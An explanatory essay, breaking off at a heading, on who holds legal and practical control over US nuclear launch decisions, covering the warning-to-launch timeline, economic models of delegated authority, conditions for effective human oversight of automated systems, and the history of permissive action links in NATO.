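# Legal and Practical Control of Nuclear Launch: Delegating to Machines or Sharing Authority Among People

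## How does a decision to launch nuclear weapons become a launch?

Nuclear launch authority is the power to order the use of nuclear weapons. Nine countries have these weapons, and each needs a rule on who may give the order and a way to send it to the crews of missiles, submarines and aircraft. Much of the American system is secret, but officials and researchers have described enough of it to trace an order almost minute by minute. Sensors detect an apparent attack, officers judge whether it is real, the president hears the options and chooses, and crews fire if ordered to. For a missile coming from Russia, all of this has to happen within about half an hour.

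The people, sensors, networks and procedures that carry warning to leaders and orders to weapons are called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), a briefing for members of the US Congress, estimates that NC3 includes 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. According to *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters, the command system must ensure that authorised use goes ahead "under all threats and scenarios" and must also prevent accidental or unauthorised use.

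Those two duties are called the always/never problem because the weapons must always work when properly ordered and never work otherwise. Specialists, including Harvey, also call them positive and negative control. A measure that serves one duty tends to weaken the other. A lock that opens only with a code from a distant headquarters will stop a rogue crew, but it will also stop a loyal crew if the headquarters is destroyed before it sends the code. Shortening the launch procedure makes retaliation more certain but leaves less time to notice a mistake.

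### Who may give the order

In the United States, only the president may order the use of nuclear weapons. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, traces the first written version of this rule to a 1948 National Security Council paper; the Department of Defense reaffirmed it in a 2024 report to Congress. Its legal basis is partly the president's constitutional role as commander-in-chief and partly habit. In 1962, John F. Kennedy told Denmark's foreign minister that there was no logical reason for a president to hold this decision, but "History had given him this power." The rule covers first use as well as retaliation.

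Advisers may inform the president, recommend an option and argue against a bad one, but neither they nor Congress can veto the president's decision. The Congressional Research Service summarises a 2021 memorandum in which Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the president's chief military adviser, placed himself in the "chain of communication" but outside the "chain of command". Officers must obey lawful orders and may refuse unlawful ones, but the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal. Military lawyers also review the prepared options in advance, so an officer ordered to carry one out would struggle to argue that it was patently illegal.

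Sources differ on the role of the secretary of defense. By statute, the normal military chain of command runs from the president through the secretary to the senior commanders, unless the president directs otherwise. Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control* says the secretary "or other official" generally verifies that a launch order came from the president. Bruce Blair, a Princeton researcher and co-founder of the disarmament movement Global Zero, denies in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (2018) that the secretary confirms the order "or otherwise bless[es] it in any way". In *Loose Cannons* (2020), he says the statute's exception is likely why the launch procedure skips the secretary. Neither account gives the secretary a right to refuse. They may also differ less than they seem to, since verifying an order means checking who gave it, and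 on Blair's account a duty officer at the Pentagon does that with a code.

### From the first sensor to the crews

The political scientist Peter Feaver distinguishes cases where the military wakes up the president from cases where the president wakes up the military. In the second kind, no missile is on its way, and consultation can last for days. The president can cut it short by opening an emergency conference at any hour through a military aide. Blair estimates that ordering a prepared option takes minutes, while a newly devised one could take hours or days.

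Planners designed the system around the first kind of case, a surprise attack. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives a timetable for this case that starts when a Russian missile leaves the ground.

Within a minute of a rocket's launch, infrared satellites detect the heat of its exhaust. They immediately send the data to several command centres, including NORAD, the joint US and Canadian warning command in Colorado; Strategic Command in Nebraska, which runs the US nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Stealthy cruise missiles launched from submarines off the coast would probably go undetected for their whole flight.

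**Assessment.** By minute four, the warning teams must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that nuclear missiles threaten North America. They consider context as well as sensor data, so an alarm during a crisis with Russia carries more weight than the same alarm on a quiet day. Procedure also calls for dual phenomenology, which is confirmation by two sensor types that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required from the Pentagon, treats this double confirmation as a condition for calling a threat viable. In Blair's timetable, however, ground radars detect the missiles only between minutes ten and fifteen, so the first call to the president would rest on satellite data and context, and the radars would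 report while the president was already deliberating.

**Emergency conference.** If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and dial in whichever advisers they can reach, between minutes four and nine. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that junior people normally join the call before senior ones and the president joins last, though in a massive surprise attack the duty officers would probably bring in the president immediately. Blair reports that in exercises and real incidents over the decade before 2018, notification often failed to reach advisers in time, and occasionally only the president and the head of Strategic Command were left to talk.

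Around minute nine, the head of Strategic Command takes about a minute to brief the president on the threat, the available responses and their consequences, chiefly civilian deaths in Russia, and makes a recommendation. The responses come from a book of war plans in the "football", a satchel that a military aide keeps near the president. Planners at Strategic Command revise the plans continually, for instance by removing a missile silo that Russia has dismantled.

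**Choice.** From minute ten to minute seventeen the president takes in updates, consults anyone he or she wishes to consult, and decides.

**Authentication.** The president tells the Pentagon's war room which option to execute. An officer there issues a challenge, and the president answers with a code from a card known as the "biscuit". The exchange takes half a minute and proves only that the speaker is the president. The codes that unlock and launch the weapons are held in the command centres.

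**Transmission.** By minute twenty the war room has formatted the order and sent it straight to the crews. The message, shorter than a tweet, contains the chosen option, the launch time, the unlock codes and a code that lets crews check that the order is genuine. Strategic Command receives it at the same time as the crews, and Blair thinks that if its commander tried to cancel the order, it would almost certainly be too late.

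**Execution.** Crews compare the code in the message with one in their safe. If the two match, they assume the president gave the order. At this stage, coded locks and two-person rules guard against a crew acting by itself. The first land-based missiles leave their silos at minute twenty-two and the last at minute twenty-seven, just as Russian warheads begin to explode. Submarines start firing at minute thirty-five or later, and bombers need eight to twelve hours to reach their launch points.

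### How many minutes are left for the decision

The seven minutes in Blair's timetable are based on the assumption that the president wants to fire before the attack lands. This is called launch under attack, which means firing after warning of incoming missiles but before they destroy the forces they target. The option exists mainly for the intercontinental missiles, which sit in fixed silos at known locations, while submarines at sea can wait for months.

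Other estimates of the decision time differ, largely because they subtract different steps. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Hair-Trigger and Launch-on-Warning* subtracts ten minutes for detection from a 25-minute flight, which leaves less than 15, but it does not subtract the time needed to launch. Blair's figures for the steps after the decision, five minutes to the first missile and ten to the last, would reduce that estimate to between five and ten minutes. The Congressional Research Service reports estimates of under ten minutes. The Nuclear Threat Initiative subtracts both the time needed to rule out a false alarm and the time needed to launch, which leaves "at best 2-3 minutes". Even on Blair's timetable, a president who waited for radar confirmation at minute fifteen would have two minutes to decide.

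Estimates also differ on how long the launch itself takes. Brown and Lewis, in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, put it at two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for submarine missiles. In a 1975 report from the RAND research institute, included in a National Security Archive collection, land-based missiles reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision.

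A missile from a submarine close to the coast could arrive in about 15 minutes, half the time a missile from Russia would take. Blair's timetable does not cover this case, but his figures allow a rough calculation. The middle column below uses the pace of the 2019 timetable. The last column uses the fastest figures from his 2018 article, in which the briefing takes 30 seconds and all silo missiles are launched within five minutes of the order. It also assumes that the president is on the line the moment the warning teams report.

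| Step (minutes after enemy launch) | Missile from Russia | Submarine missile, same pace | Submarine missile, fastest pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Warning teams give first assessment | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| President joins the conference | by 9 | by 9 | 4 |
| Briefing ends | 10 | 10 | 4.5 |
| President must have chosen | 17 | 10 | 10 |
| War room has authenticated the president | 17.5 | 10.5 | 10 |
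| Order has gone out | 20 | 13 | 12 |
| First silo missiles leave | 22 | 15 | 13 |
| Last silo missiles leave | 27 | 20 | 15 |
| First enemy warheads arrive | 27–30 | 15 | 15 |
| **Time left for the decision** | **7** | **0** | **5.5** |

At the ordinary pace, no time remains to decide, and even an instant decision would allow only the first missiles to launch in time. The five and a half minutes in the last column require every earlier step to go perfectly. Both figures are approximate, and a warhead would take longer to reach silos deep in the interior than a city near the coast.

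Washington is such a city, which raises the separate danger of decapitation, an attack that kills or cuts off the leaders who can order retaliation. Chambers and colleagues consider an attack on the national leadership the most worrying threat in terms of decision time. In that case, the president must get the order out before impact, but the missiles need not have left their silos by then. Sending the order takes three minutes on Blair's timetable, which would leave two minutes to decide. The United States keeps airborne command posts so that it can still control its forces if the fixed posts are lost.

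A president may also choose to "ride out" an attack, which means absorbing it and responding later with the forces that survive. According to Chambers and colleagues, successive administrations have made it policy not to rely on launch under attack, and Dumbacher notes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that the Biden administration confirmed this in 2022. Chambers and colleagues therefore object to describing the process as a conveyor belt. In their view, a launch is possible but never the default, and strong pressure to launch quickly would arise only in a massive attack on US forces that looked likely to succeed, which they consider extremely unlikely.

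Blair would reply that policy and procedure have diverged. He quotes Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, who recalled that commanders never accepted riding out an attack at the operational level and built a system that pushed the president towards launching first. Blair says that as late as 2018, exercises still pressed presidents to decide in six minutes or less. Chambers and colleagues do not describe such exercises, but they advise against structuring conference procedures to put pressure on the president, which suggests they think such pressure is possible.

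### In, on and out of the loop

Short deadlines are one reason to automate more of the launch process, and three terms describe how much control people keep. With a human in the loop, a system cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself unless a person watching it stops it. With a human out of the loop, it acts by itself and nobody can approve or stop the action.

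The practical difference is what happens when the person does nothing. Suppose software could read the warning data and send the launch order. If the president were in the loop and had not responded by minute seventeen, the missiles would not launch. If the president were on the loop, they would launch, whether the president was hesitating, out of contact or dead. The first arrangement favours "never" but is vulnerable to decapitation, while the second favours "always" but is vulnerable to a false alarm that nobody cancels in time.

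Phrases like "human in the loop" describe single steps better than whole systems. A satellite reports a heat plume without human approval, while a missile crew will not fire until it has checked a code. Since 2022, the United States has promised as official policy to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions, so the policy covers the warning and the briefing as well as the order.

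Under the current chain of command, a launch order cannot reach the crews without the president's authorization. But by minute ten, planners have written the options, warning officers have rated the threat and a general has recommended a response. After minute twenty, almost no one could recall the order. Which of these steps determines the outcome?

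## What is the difference between legal control and practical control?

Legal control is the right, recognised in law or doctrine, to order or withhold a nuclear launch. In the United States, only the president has it. Practical control is the ability to determine by one's own assessment whether a launch happens. A president can give the final approval without having practical control. If the president would have approved whatever the head of Strategic Command recommended, the commander's assessment determined whether the launch happened.

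People can also have some practical control without any legal right. The warning teams have no authority to order a launch, but if they report no confidence in an alarm, the president may never hear about it and so could not order a launch under attack. The teams cannot cause a launch in the same way, because a report of high confidence only starts a conference. The people who can stop a launch may therefore be different from those who can start one. Physical possession can also give people practical control without legal control. Around 1960, for example, allied forces in NATO had American weapons within reach that they had no right to use.

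Sometimes nobody has practical control. If a faulty sensor shows a convincing attack and everyone in the chain follows procedure, the fault determines the outcome, even though several people approved it.

Economists and political scientists have studied the same gap between legal and practical control in companies and in votes on public spending. In their models, someone can keep the right to make a decision but lose control of it by knowing too little or having too few options.

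### When the adviser knows more than the leader

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, "effective control over decisions". The paper is about boards, managers and employees, but its two terms correspond closely to legal and practical control.

In their model, a superior and a subordinate must choose one project or none. There are at least three projects, which look identical at first. Each person would be badly harmed by at least one of them, so picking at random is worse than doing nothing. With probability E, the superior learns how every project would turn out, and with probability e, the subordinate does. A person who does not learn this still cannot tell the projects apart. The subordinate then makes a recommendation, and the superior decides.

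If the superior knows the facts, she picks her own favourite and can ignore the recommendation. If only the subordinate knows them, she approves his proposal, because any change she made would be a guess. If neither knows, he admits it and nothing happens. His proposal therefore settles the matter with probability:

(1 − E) × e

Suppose a leader has the sole right to decide but independently finds out what is going on in only 10% of cases, while an adviser does so in 90%. The adviser's proposal settles the cases where only the adviser knows, which are 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the total. The leader's own judgement settles 10%, and in the other 9% neither knows and nothing happens.

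How often the leader gets a bad result depends on both the 81% and how far the adviser wants the same things she does. In the simplest version of the model, only two projects are worth considering, and α is the chance that both people prefer the same one. If α is 0.8, then in about 16% of cases (0.81 × 0.2) the leader approves a project she would not have chosen. She would be content with most of the decisions, so she might not notice how rarely she had made the choice herself.

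The same model explains why a sensible leader might not try to learn more when she has a well-informed and trustworthy adviser. Let B be the value to her of her favourite project, and suppose the other worthwhile project is worth nothing to her. She gets B if she learns the facts and αeB on average if she relies on the adviser, so learning the facts gains her (1 − αe)B. When α is 0.8, that gain is 0.6B if the adviser knows the answer half the time, but only 0.28B if he knows it 90% of the time.

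The stakes of a nuclear decision are so high that even a small chance of correcting a mistake would justify extensive checking. But checking takes time, and Aghion and Tirole list urgency and overload among the conditions that shift real authority to subordinates. They give the example of company directors who first get involved when the annual report arrives and are "usually forced to rubber-stamp" it. A president who joins a conference at minute nine and must decide by minute seventeen is in much the same position.

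The adviser may also have a reason to keep the leader ignorant. In the model, he benefits from helping her learn the facts only if the chance that her choice would suit him exceeds the chance that he learns the facts himself. An adviser who learns the facts 90% of the time would therefore rather share nothing, unless her favourite project is also his favourite more than 90% of the time.

This rubber-stamping depends on the model's assumption that the adviser's favourite project is at least as good for the leader as doing nothing. A president could reject that assumption. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider what happens if one of the possible proposals would leave the leader worse off than inaction. She can then withhold approval until the adviser produces evidence that rules that proposal out. This requires "hard information", meaning evidence she can verify for herself.

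A launch on a false warning would be far worse than no launch, so a president has good reason to demand such evidence. It is hard to get in time, however. Radar tracks would come closest, but they arrive when the president is already deliberating, and she would still hear about them from officers. The right to refuse therefore gives even an uninformed leader some practical control, provided she is willing to use it and can bear the consequences of waiting.

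### When someone else writes the options

A leader who knows all the facts can still lose control if someone else chooses her options. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models votes on public spending, such as Oregon's referendums on school budgets. An official, called the agenda setter, proposes a budget. Voters can only accept it or fall back on an amount already set by law. The official wants the largest possible budget and knows what voters want, so he proposes the most that a majority will accept.

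The same reasoning applies when one leader, instead of a group of voters, decides how far to escalate. Suppose 0 stands for doing nothing and higher numbers stand for larger nuclear responses. The leader would choose 3 if she were offered every option, and she minds a response that is too large exactly as much as one that is too small. Since 0 and 6 are equally far from 3, she prefers anything between them to doing nothing. If a planner who wants 8 offered her only 8, she would refuse. He offers only 5.9 instead, and she accepts a response nearly twice as large as the one she wanted, although nobody has deceived or overruled her.

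The figure of 6 depends on her minding both kinds of error equally. A leader who minds an excessive response twice as much as an inadequate one would refuse anything above 4.5. The planner would still get more than the leader wanted, but by a smaller margin.

Romer and Rosenthal's main finding is that the agenda setter gains more when the voters face a worse fall-back, which is what happens if they refuse. In the nuclear example, suppose doing nothing would mean losing the land-based missiles, and the leader finds this as bad as a response five steps from the one she prefers. She would then accept any response up to 8, and the planner would get everything he wanted.

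In the school referendums, the official had no influence over the fall-back. In a launch conference, the person who briefs the president on the options can also describe what will happen if the president waits. An adviser who stresses that the silos will be destroyed in fifteen minutes makes larger responses more acceptable without changing the options, and he may be sincere. Anything that makes waiting less dangerous, such as submarines that can survive an attack, gives the president more control over the size of the response.

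### Where the models fit badly

Rosenthal (2012) acknowledges in *The Setter Model* that the model places "enormous, restrictive structure" on the political process. For example, nobody in the model can make a counter-proposal, whereas a president can ask for other options. Asking could matter in a slow crisis, but planners could not devise a new option in the seven minutes of Blair's timetable.

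Real menus have also contained several options. Extra options help only if one of them is close to what the leader wants. The leader who wants 3 would pick 5 from a menu of 0, 5 and 8, and adding 9 and 10 would not change that choice.

Sending a proposal back does not necessarily weaken the person who makes the proposals. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, found that an agenda setter who can make repeated proposals gets her favourite outcome from any starting point, given a condition on preferences that holds in many settings. Their result concerns legislatures, and a single leader with settled preferences is harder to move step by step. After accepting 5.9, the leader would reject each further step towards 8, because each is further from her preferred outcome of 3. She would lose that protection if her preferences changed during the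 crisis.

Aghion and Tirole's model also fits nuclear launch poorly because it assumes that the leader and the adviser learn the facts separately, and that whoever learns them learns the truth. A president and a general mostly rely on the same satellites. If the president knows only what the general passes on, E is zero, and the general's proposal decides the outcome whenever he knows the facts, which is 90% of the time in the example. The model also leaves out false alarms, in which the general is sincere and confident but wrong.

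The models fit software badly because a program may make mistakes without having a motive. The adviser in Aghion and Tirole's model steers the leader towards a project he prefers, and the planner offers 5.9 because he wants 8. A program that ranks options may instead err because of missing data or a badly specified task, without serving anyone's interests. The parts of the models about motives then apply only to the people who designed the software or chose its settings. The arithmetic of (1 − E) × e still applies, because a leader with no information of her own has the same reasons to approve a proposal from a program as one from a general.

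In one respect, software could leave the leader worse off than a human adviser would. The adviser in the model admits when he does not know, since a random choice could hurt him too, but a program may produce a confident ranking whether or not the data support one. If the leader cannot tell the difference, she will also approve the program's proposals in the 9% of cases where neither party knew the facts and nothing happened. The program's proposals would then determine the outcome in 90% of cases, and one in ten of those proposals would not be based on knowledge of the facts.

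### Four conditions for practical control

The models show how a leader can lose control, but not how to check whether a particular official has it. Research on human oversight of artificial intelligence offers a way to check. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) concluded that a person supervising a risky automated system must meet four conditions to be able to reduce the risk. These conditions describe the supervisor rather than the machine, so they can also be applied to a president who relies on officers.

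| Condition | What it means | In a launch decision |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects | This official's yes or no changes whether the crews fire |
| Epistemic access | The person knows enough about the situation | The official knows how likely the attack is to be real, what each option would do and what remains uncertain |
| Self-control | The person can decide on any available course and follow it through | The official is alert, free from coercion and able to choose to wait |
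| Fitting intentions | The person's aims suit the role | The official wants to prevent an unjustified launch and also takes deterrence seriously |

**Causal power.** Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", which only seem to give a person influence, such as a stop button that does not work. On Blair's account, trying to cancel a launch order that crews have already received is probably a pseudo-option. An unattractive option is still real, so a president who could choose to ride out an attack has causal power, even though doing so would be terrible.

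For **epistemic access**, the person needs only enough knowledge to achieve the purpose of the oversight. For a president facing a warning, that includes knowing how the warning might be wrong. Sterz and colleagues name time pressure as one threat to this knowledge. Another is anchoring, in which people who have seen a recommendation pay more attention to evidence that agrees with it. A president who hears the recommended option before the evidence may therefore judge the evidence less well than one who hears the evidence first.

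**Self-control.** A rushed decision can still meet this condition. In an example from Sterz and colleagues, a supervisor sees a factory robot about to injure someone and hits the stop button in a split second. They count this as a real decision. By the same standard, a seven-minute deadline does not in itself deprive a president of self-control, though it may leave too little time to learn the facts. A president with hours to decide could still lack self-control if, for example, he or she were "fatigued or drunk" (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*).

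The **fitting intentions** condition is the hardest to apply to nuclear launch, because the always/never problem gives officials two conflicting duties. An official who privately resolved to refuse every order would prevent launches on false warnings but undermine deterrence. One who resolved to approve every order would support deterrence but allow those launches. Sterz and colleagues define fitting intentions relative to the person's role, so which intentions are fitting depends on what the state has asked the official to do. They also point out that accountability can distort intentions, since people who must write a report whenever they override a system may stop overriding it, even when they think it is wrong.

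Practical control, as defined here, requires causal power, epistemic access and self-control. In Sterz and colleagues' account, those three conditions also make a person morally responsible for the outcome. Fitting intentions affect how well someone uses control, not whether they have it. A vengeful president who understands the situation perfectly and can act on it has full practical control, and is dangerous for that reason. Giving a leader more practical control therefore reduces the risk of a wrongful launch only if the leader's intentions are sound.

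The conditions may also affect one another. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on human oversight, some participants oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice about what to do. After the drone crashed, they felt less knowledgeable than participants who had a choice, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. If leaders react similarly, narrowing their options could also make them feel they understand the situation less. This is weak evidence about nuclear decisions, however, because people can feel less knowledgeable without knowing less, and a drone crash has far lower stakes.

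### Meaningful human control

Debates about autonomous weapons use a related term, meaningful human control, for the idea that a person's involvement should influence the use of force and not be a formality. Sterz and colleagues treat "meaningful" and "effective" oversight as synonyms, but other writers have defined meaningful control differently.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), an influential paper by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, sets two conditions for meaningful human control. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it. The tracing condition requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system who understands what it can do and their own responsibility for it.

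The tracking and tracing conditions apply to the whole system, while Sterz and colleagues' conditions apply to one person. A system that sends a launch order automatically, in circumstances its designers foresaw and fully understood, might meet both the tracking and tracing conditions even though the president had no influence once the attack began. Sterz and colleagues' conditions would show that the president lacked causal power, but they could miss a problem that tracking would reveal, such as warning software that reacts to a sensor fault as if it were a missile. Their conditions are still the more direct test of whether the person with legal control also has practical control.

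In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) apply the idea to decision-support systems, software that gathers, interprets or ranks information for a person who decides. Nuclear early warning is one of their two main cases. They argue that the person must be able to check whether the software has read the situation correctly, form a considered view of its recommendations, foresee the effects of acting on them and filter its advice. Otherwise, the person cannot catch the system's mistakes and has only a "procedural façade of control". Most of these requirements concern knowledge, so their main worry is what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access.

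Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe a similar danger, in which badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. But they judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. That standard is practical for brain scans, for example, because hospitals do many of them and can check them later. No country has launched nuclear weapons under attack, so nobody can compare how often different arrangements lead to the right decision, and any judgment about them has to rely on evidence about the conditions rather than the results.

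### Are these terms too vague to apply?

Critics often object that nobody can say exactly when an arrangement satisfies any of these terms. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, found that states have no shared definitions of human control, meaningful human control or human in the loop. In the debate on autonomous weapons, the United Kingdom says that human involvement will vary with the weapon and the circumstances, and Russia objects to the notion of "meaningful" control. The United States largely avoids the word "control" and asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the use of force, though "appropriate" is no more precise than "meaningful".

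Sterz and colleagues concede that their conditions are vague, since they depend on words such as "sufficient" and "fitting". They consider this an advantage, because a factory robot and a university admissions system need different kinds of supervision. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough in a given setting. This is reasonable for a general theory but would be a serious weakness in a treaty, because a government could describe almost any arrangement as sufficient, and other governments would have no agreed standard for challenging it.

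The objection has less force when we compare arrangements, because a comparison does not need an exact threshold. A president who sees both satellite and radar evidence has more epistemic access than one who sees only satellite evidence, wherever the threshold for "sufficient" access is set. Some failures are also clear under any definition. For example, an official whose refusal would not stop the launch lacks causal power.

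The conditions also become more precise when applied to a particular official at a particular moment. If the president had refused at minute sixteen, would the crews have held their fire? What did the president learn from anyone other than the person recommending the launch? What evidence would have led the president to refuse, and could it have arrived in time? These questions have factual answers, although secrecy may hide them. People who agreed on every answer could still disagree about whether seven minutes and a one-minute briefing gave the president enough knowledge to decide.

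## How do states stop a launch that nobody authorised?

In late 1960, five members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear weapons for the US Congress, toured more than fifteen weapon sites in eight countries from Britain to Turkey. They found American nuclear bombs on aircraft that allied pilots would fly, and American warheads on missiles that allied crews would launch. By law the weapons belonged to the United States and only the president could release them, but allied crews worked within reach of them every day and very few Americans were there to prevent unauthorised use. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1961) called this system of custody "fictional" in a February 1961 letter to President Kennedy.

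Slocombe (2006) recounts in *Democratic Civilian Control of Nuclear Weapons* that political leaders distrusted complete military control, so they gave physical custody of the first weapons to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission in the United States and to the KGB in the Soviet Union. That arrangement was too slow for a war in Europe that might start without notice. American officials thought they had to mount the weapons on allied aircraft on alert and on missiles at their launch sites to spread them widely and have them ready quickly, according to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence* (2020), a reprint of a commentary on declassified documents.

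### What American custody amounted to

*Operation of NATO Stockpile Program* (1962) is a State Department observer's account of an inspection of allied bases in April 1962. At the sites for Jupiter, a medium-range missile, three missiles stood upright with their warheads attached, ready to launch within fifteen minutes. Host-country guards controlled the gate and patrolled around the missiles. Normally one American walked the site to keep the warheads under "surveillance". An American officer in the launch van wore the keys that released the missiles for fuelling and firing, and a host-country officer kept a separate firing key in a safe.

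One observer concluded that American custody of the Jupiter warheads was "essentially symbolic". The Americans carried pistols only to protect themselves, and they could not reach the warheads unless the host country's crew lowered the missiles to the ground. If that crew had tried to launch without permission, the quickest ways to stop it would have been to shoot holes in the missile or wreck the van with a grenade.

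Allied forces "could easily help themselves" to weapons already fitted to aircraft or missiles, and the United States had no effective plan to prevent it. The observer thought it prudent to expect a commander in a crisis to use everything available, without assuming that the allies were disloyal. The president's right to withhold these weapons therefore depended on the restraint of people outside the American chain of command.

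Part of the trouble was that the law was vague. In a closed session in September 1962, transcribed by the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), the committee's chairman, Chet Holifield, pointed out that the Atomic Energy Act never used the word "custody". It referred to transfer and possession, and he thought possession had in some cases in effect passed to the allies. The Eisenhower administration had resisted a law on "joint possession" because it would limit American freedom of action. Senator Wallace Bennett, another member of the 1960 tour, feared that local pressures would weaken custody until there was "nothing much left but a paper".

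### From Agnew's proposal to Kennedy's order

Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist, toured with the committee as a consultant. He later recalled seeing a single young American sentry beside armed aircraft in Germany. During the tour he suggested fitting the weapons with an electronic device, with a master control held by Americans, to protect against seizure or what Holifield called a "Colonel's Revolt". When the committee returned, it took the idea to the Atomic Energy Commission, and the weapons laboratories began developing it.

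Kennedy took up the wider problem within weeks of Holifield's letter. The *NSAM List*, a catalogue of his national security directives, includes one from April 1961 on securing weapons in NATO Europe against unauthorised use. That August, during the Berlin crisis, he asked a task force under General Earle Partridge for urgent measures to strengthen control. OpEdNews reports that Partridge found the safeguards on US-controlled weapons adequate but recommended steps to prevent the seizure of weapons assigned to allied forces.

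Meanwhile, the weapons kept moving. *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1962) records a meeting on 1 May at which officials told the committee that Kennedy had decided to resume sending nuclear weapons to allied forces. Four weeks later his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, sent him a memorandum on what a lock could achieve. Wiesner listed four possible aims, each technically harder than the one before:

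1. to stop a single deranged person;
2. to satisfy the legal and political requirements of American control;
3. to prevent unauthorised use by American or allied forces during high tension or combat;
4. to make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seized it.

He thought existing safeguards already met the first aim, at least in part, but that the fourth required a mechanism that would destroy the weapon if someone tampered with it. He said the available equipment would protect against a deranged individual, but claimed only that it would "deter" unauthorised use by the forces holding the weapons, not that it would prevent it.

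Wiesner set out five programmes. The smallest cost $2.9 million and covered the Jupiters and the allied aircraft on alert. The largest cost about $23 million and covered every weapon dispersed to NATO commands, including those for American forces and for carrier aircraft in European waters. Kennedy chose the largest on 6 June 1962 in National Security Action Memorandum 160. That memorandum and Wiesner's analysis both appear in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). The following March, the United States National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the programme first claim on resources.

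The committee that had promoted the locks now thought Kennedy was going too far. Holifield had wanted protection for weapons in allied hands, but he objected to locks on American ships, where they might delay or obstruct a proper launch. General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, shared the worry. "We can be disarmed, in effect," he said, by a hurried device that kept commanders from using their weapons. He feared that American troops would be left with unusable weapons if an explosion destroyed the headquarters or cut communications. The fear was realistic, since the committee had found one base that relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris. In *Interview with Harold M. Agnew* (Palevsky, 2005), Agnew also recalled military opposition to the lock.

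Wiesner had anticipated this objection. He argued that any link that could carry an order to fire could also carry the number that opened the lock, and that in an emergency the president could release the numbers to American officers in the field beforehand. His first point holds as long as an order can get through, but in the case Lemnitzer raised, neither the order nor the number could. Releasing the numbers early would solve that problem, but it would return the weapons to the state of control that had alarmed the committee.

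### How a lock differs from a second key or a code

Wiesner's "permissive link" became known as the permissive action link, or PAL. It is a lock that keeps a weapon unusable until someone enters a code kept elsewhere. The first long-range warheads and many aircraft bombs had an electro-mechanical lock that needed a preset number. Bombs that were hard to modify had a combination lock over the socket for an arming plug. For shorter-range missiles and artillery shells, the plan was to store the plugs in safes that could destroy their contents. The programme had no lock for the Davy Crockett, a battlefield weapon, because it was small and troops might carry it close to the front.

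A permissive action link (PAL) locks a nuclear weapon so that nobody can use it without a code. How much control this gives the president depends on who has the code. Wiesner noted that a commander at any level could hold it, even the American officer guarding the weapon. In that case the lock would still stop an ally who stole the weapon, but it would not stop the officer from using it without the president's approval.

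The **two-person rule** guards against mistakes or sabotage by one person. No one may handle or launch a nuclear weapon alone, so each person can watch the other. At the European bases, allied personnel helped enforce the rule on Americans. Separated launch keys apply the same principle to firing. In a launch centre for Minuteman, the American silo-based missile, the two key switches are too far apart for one officer to turn both, and a crew in another centre must normally turn its keys as well.

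A two-person rule protects best when the two officers decide independently. Suppose, for illustration, that one officer in a thousand would launch without orders. If the officers in each pair were independent, both would be willing in only one pair in a million. In a mutiny, however, both may have the same motive or obey the same rebellious commander, in which case the second officer adds little protection. A permissive action link (PAL), which locks the weapon until a code is entered, would still block the launch if the code were held elsewhere.

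**Order authentication** is most useful against an outsider who sends a false order. Matching codes show the crew that a message came from a command centre entitled to send it. Unlike a lock, authentication cannot stop a crew that has already decided to fire, so it relies on the crew being loyal. Submarine crews may have a further check. According to Blair, a submarine that received a launch order with no earlier rise in alert would surface to confirm it, which would make the boat easier to detect.

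All three measures can also stop a launch that the president has properly ordered. Lemnitzer feared this would happen if communications broke down, and Slocombe, a former US under secretary of defense, adds that crews might doubt a genuine order. He also stresses that technical keys work alongside military discipline. Most unauthorised launches never begin because officers obey orders they dislike, but the same habit makes them unlikely to question an order that passes its checks.

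The locks also do not protect equally well throughout a war. War on the Rocks notes that American safeguards concentrate on the period before the president authorises any nuclear use. The article argues that unauthorised launch becomes a greater danger after a first limited strike, because fighting a war requires flexibility that conflicts with tight control.

### Were the Minuteman codes set to zeros?

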